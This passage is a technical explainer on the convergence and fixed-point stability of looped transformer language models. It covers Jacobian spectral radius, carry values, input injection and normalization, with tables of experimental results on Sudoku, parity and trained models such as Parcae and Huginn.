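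The linear part also makes convergence look much faster than it is. A carry of 0.3 would give about four decimal digits of accuracy after eight passes, but at the average ρ(J) of 0.841, a quarter of the error would remain.

In these networks, ρ(J) is never smaller than the carry. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's channels, so adding the same constant to all channels of a token does not change R. Only Ā acts on the added constant, multiplying it by the carry, so the carry is an eigenvalue of J. This argument does not apply to Parcae itself, whose normalization does not subtract the mean.

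Layer normalization also divides by the standard deviation of the channels. Doubling the state therefore roughly halves the sensitivity of R. At a fixed point, h* = ah* + R, so h* = R/(1 − a), and a larger carry a leads to a larger state and a less sensitive block. In the measured networks, the operator norm of ∂R/∂h was about 2.5(1 − a). Adding the carry gives a simple upper bound on the operator norm of J:

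a + 2.5(1 − a) = 1 + 1.5(1 − a)

This is above 1 for every carry below 1, so the bound can never prove that the loop is a contraction.

Wider networks settled more slowly when the carry was high. With a carry of 0.9 and 100 initializations per width, the averages over the networks that settled were:

| Width | 1 − ρ(J) | Passes until settled | Did not settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.021 | 1,200 | 17% |
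| 64 | 0.015 | 1,700 | 20% |
| 128 | 0.009 | 3,300 | 19% |
| 256 | 0.006 | 4,800 | 29% |

A further 4% to 10% of the networks were still converging when the runs ended. The gap between ρ(J) and 1 shrinks roughly as width to the power −2/3. Extrapolating this to large language models is risky because the gap stayed near 0.10 up to width 256 at a carry of 0.3. The number of attention heads also increased with width, so width may not be the only cause of the shrinking gap.

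Parcae learns a separate entry of Ā for each channel, and one slow channel is enough to slow the whole loop. With all 32 entries at 0.5, a network settled in 168 passes. When Buehlmaier raised one entry to 0.99, ρ(J) rose from 0.901 to 0.991 and the loop needed 1,535 passes. The operator norm fell from 1.48 to 0.992, so near the new fixed point every pass shrinks every error, even though convergence is about nine times slower.

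### Correct answers before the loop settles

Settling to a fixed point may not be desirable. Buehlmaier trained a small looped transformer to copy a symbol across six blank positions. Each position could attend only to itself and the one before it, so the symbol moved one position per pass and needed seven passes to arrive. Training always used eight passes. The network was correct every time after eight passes, 89% of the time after nine, and 42% after ten. From twelve passes on, it did no better than chance, about 7%.

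Training made the fixed point more stable, reducing the Jacobian's spectral radius, ρ(J), from 0.84 to between 0.72 and 0.73. But the network's output layers could not recover the symbol from the fixed point. At the useful state, after eight passes, ρ(J) was 1.24 for one input and 1.66 for another, although the iteration later converged for both.

Training with a random number of passes between 7 and 16 kept the answers accurate over more passes. Accuracy was high throughout that range but fell outside it.

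The networks did not need the linear part to remember the symbol. With Ā fixed at zero and training at eight passes, nine out of ten networks learned the task. On its own, the linear network would reach its fixed point in one step and retain nothing of earlier states, so all the information travelled through R. But when the number of passes varied during training, all four networks with Ā = 0 stayed at chance, while a carry of 0.5 worked. Buehlmaier suggests that the carry makes optimization easier in the same way as a skip connection, which lets a signal bypass a layer.

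### Input injection and forgetting

Blayney and colleagues compared randomly initialized 12-layer loops with and without input injection. None of the designs was stable without injection, but most reached a fixed point with it, although the arrangement of normalization layers used in Ouro remained unstable. For models that normalize the inputs to each layer but not the state itself, they also computed the eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian and found that injection moved them inside the unit circle.

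The linear part explains some of this effect. Ā is the identity without injection, but it starts as a random matrix when the input is injected through a learned matrix. Glorot initialization gives the entries of a D × 2D matrix a variance of 2/(3D), so by the circular law ρ(Ā) is about √(2/3), or 0.82, in a wide network. In this explanation, stability comes from the matrix that multiplies the state, not from the input. Adding e directly to the state would leave Ā equal to the identity.

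Labovich shows that when a looped transformer without input injection is stable, its final state becomes insensitive to the input. The input enters only as the starting state x_0, and by the chain rule, the derivative of the final state with respect to x_0 is the product of the Jacobians of all passes. If the state converges to a fixed point with ρ < 1, this product shrinks toward zero by a factor of about ρ per pass, so a loop that converges faster also loses the input's influence faster. At ρ = 0.9, the effect of a small change in the input shrinks to roughly 0.003% of its original size after 100 passes.

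When the spectral radius ρ is above 1, the loop almost never reaches the fixed point. Labovich finds that as ρ approaches 1 from below, the gradient with respect to the weights can become arbitrarily large. The input can select one of several fixed points, but a small change in the input usually doesn't change which one is selected, so the gradient provides little information about how to improve the selection.

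With injection, a spectral radius below 1 is an advantage, because the influence of the arbitrary starting state still fades but the influence of the input x persists. The derivative of the state with respect to x converges to (I − J)^(-1) ∂f/∂x, which has the same form as the derivative with respect to the weights. For the single unit z = 0.5z + x, each pass halves the effect of the starting state, while raising x by 1 raises the fixed point by 2.

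Experiments with one-layer looped transformers are consistent with this. Labovich trained them to compute the running parity of 32-bit strings (whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) and tested them on 512-bit strings. No configuration without injection solved a single test string, while the best configurations with injection solved nearly all of them. In Sudoku and chess, where the board size is the same in training and testing, networks without injection solved some of the harder puzzles, but always fewer than the best networks with injection.

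### Stable loops with an unstable linear part

In the older designs, R acts on W₁h + W₂e, so the Jacobian of a pass is (I + R′)W₁, where R′ is the derivative of R with respect to this sum. In one dimension with W₁ = 2, the loop is stable when R′ lies between −1.5 and −0.5. A loop can therefore be stable even with a large W₁ if the network's attention and feed-forward layers counteract changes in the state.

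Labovich measured both spectral radii in trained Sudoku models, using five puzzles for each. These are the one-block models of this design:

| Normalizes its output | Learning rate | ρ(W₁) | ρ(J) | Puzzles on which the state converged | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.001 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 16.2% |
| yes | 0.003 | 3.90 | 0.96 | 4 of 5 | 2.4% |
| no | 0.001 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 5 of 5 | 21.0% |
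| no | 0.003 | 1.06 | 0.97 | 4 of 5 | 0.0% |

Wherever the state converged, the average ρ(J) was below 1, even when ρ(W₁) was 3.90. Prairie et al. and Blayney et al. both describe ρ(Ā) < 1 as necessary for stability. The model in the last row is a counterexample, because it does not normalize its state and so has exactly the form they analyse.

A large ρ(W₁) is still a warning sign. On Sudoku, chess and parity, no model of this design that lacked output normalization solved any hard test problem once its ρ(W₁) exceeded 1.1. High learning rates drove ρ(W₁) up, as they did in the diverging runs of Prairie and colleagues.

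Labovich also tested a design in which the injected input affects only what the layers add to the state. The old state passes through unchanged, so J is the identity plus a correction. For the fixed point to be stable, the correction must move every eigenvalue from 1 to inside the unit circle. Without output normalization, none of four such models converged on any of the five puzzles.

Output normalization stabilizes a loop by shrinking its Jacobian. In the model with ρ(W₁) = 3.90, the Jacobian's spectral radius was 0.96 with the normalization's factor and 39.1 without it, computed at the same states. Normalization shrinks differences where the features vary widely and amplifies them only where the features are nearly equal, which would reconcile this result with Sato's finding that group normalization slowed the convergence of a multiscale DEQ.

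### Larger trained models

Blayney and colleagues report ρ(Ā) after training for larger models. It is 0.48 in a version of Llama that other researchers converted into a looped model, 0.45 in a similar conversion of TinyLlama, and 0.52 in one of OLMo-2. The corresponding value is 0.24 for Huginn, a language model trained as a loop from the start, but the linear analysis does not apply to Huginn because it normalizes its state. None of these values shows that ρ(J) is below 1, since some of Buehlmaier's networks failed to settle with a carry of 0.3.

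The behaviour of the state is better evidence of stability. When Blayney and colleagues ran Huginn, the converted Llama and a 770-million-parameter Parcae for 128 passes, the state settled quickly on the vast majority of tokens, so the fixed points are very probably stable. Ouro, whose state keeps drifting, performs worse when it runs for more passes than in training.

Blayney and colleagues also tested the linear part in isolation. They trained 140-million-parameter variants of Parcae that replaced Ā with a single fixed number between 0.25 and 1. Training used eight passes on average and at most 16. At 1, the state kept growing and the perplexity rose once the model ran for longer than in training. At 0.25, both remained stable. These results match the bound M/(1 − a), which becomes infinite at a = 1.

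Parcae's loss after T passes closely follows the curve

L(T) = L_∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

where L_∞, Z and z are fitted constants. One would expect this shape if each pass shrank the error in the state by a constant factor and the loss followed the error. Buehlmaier proposes ρ(J) as that factor but calls this a hypothesis, because the loss could combine several parts that decay at different rates.

The fits also suggest that training affects the rate. Prairie and colleagues found that z is inversely proportional to the average number of passes in training, so a model trained with 12 passes approaches its final loss half as fast per pass as one trained with six. If ρ(J) does determine the rate, training with more passes brings ρ(J) closer to 1. In either case, the improvement levels off near the number of passes used in training.
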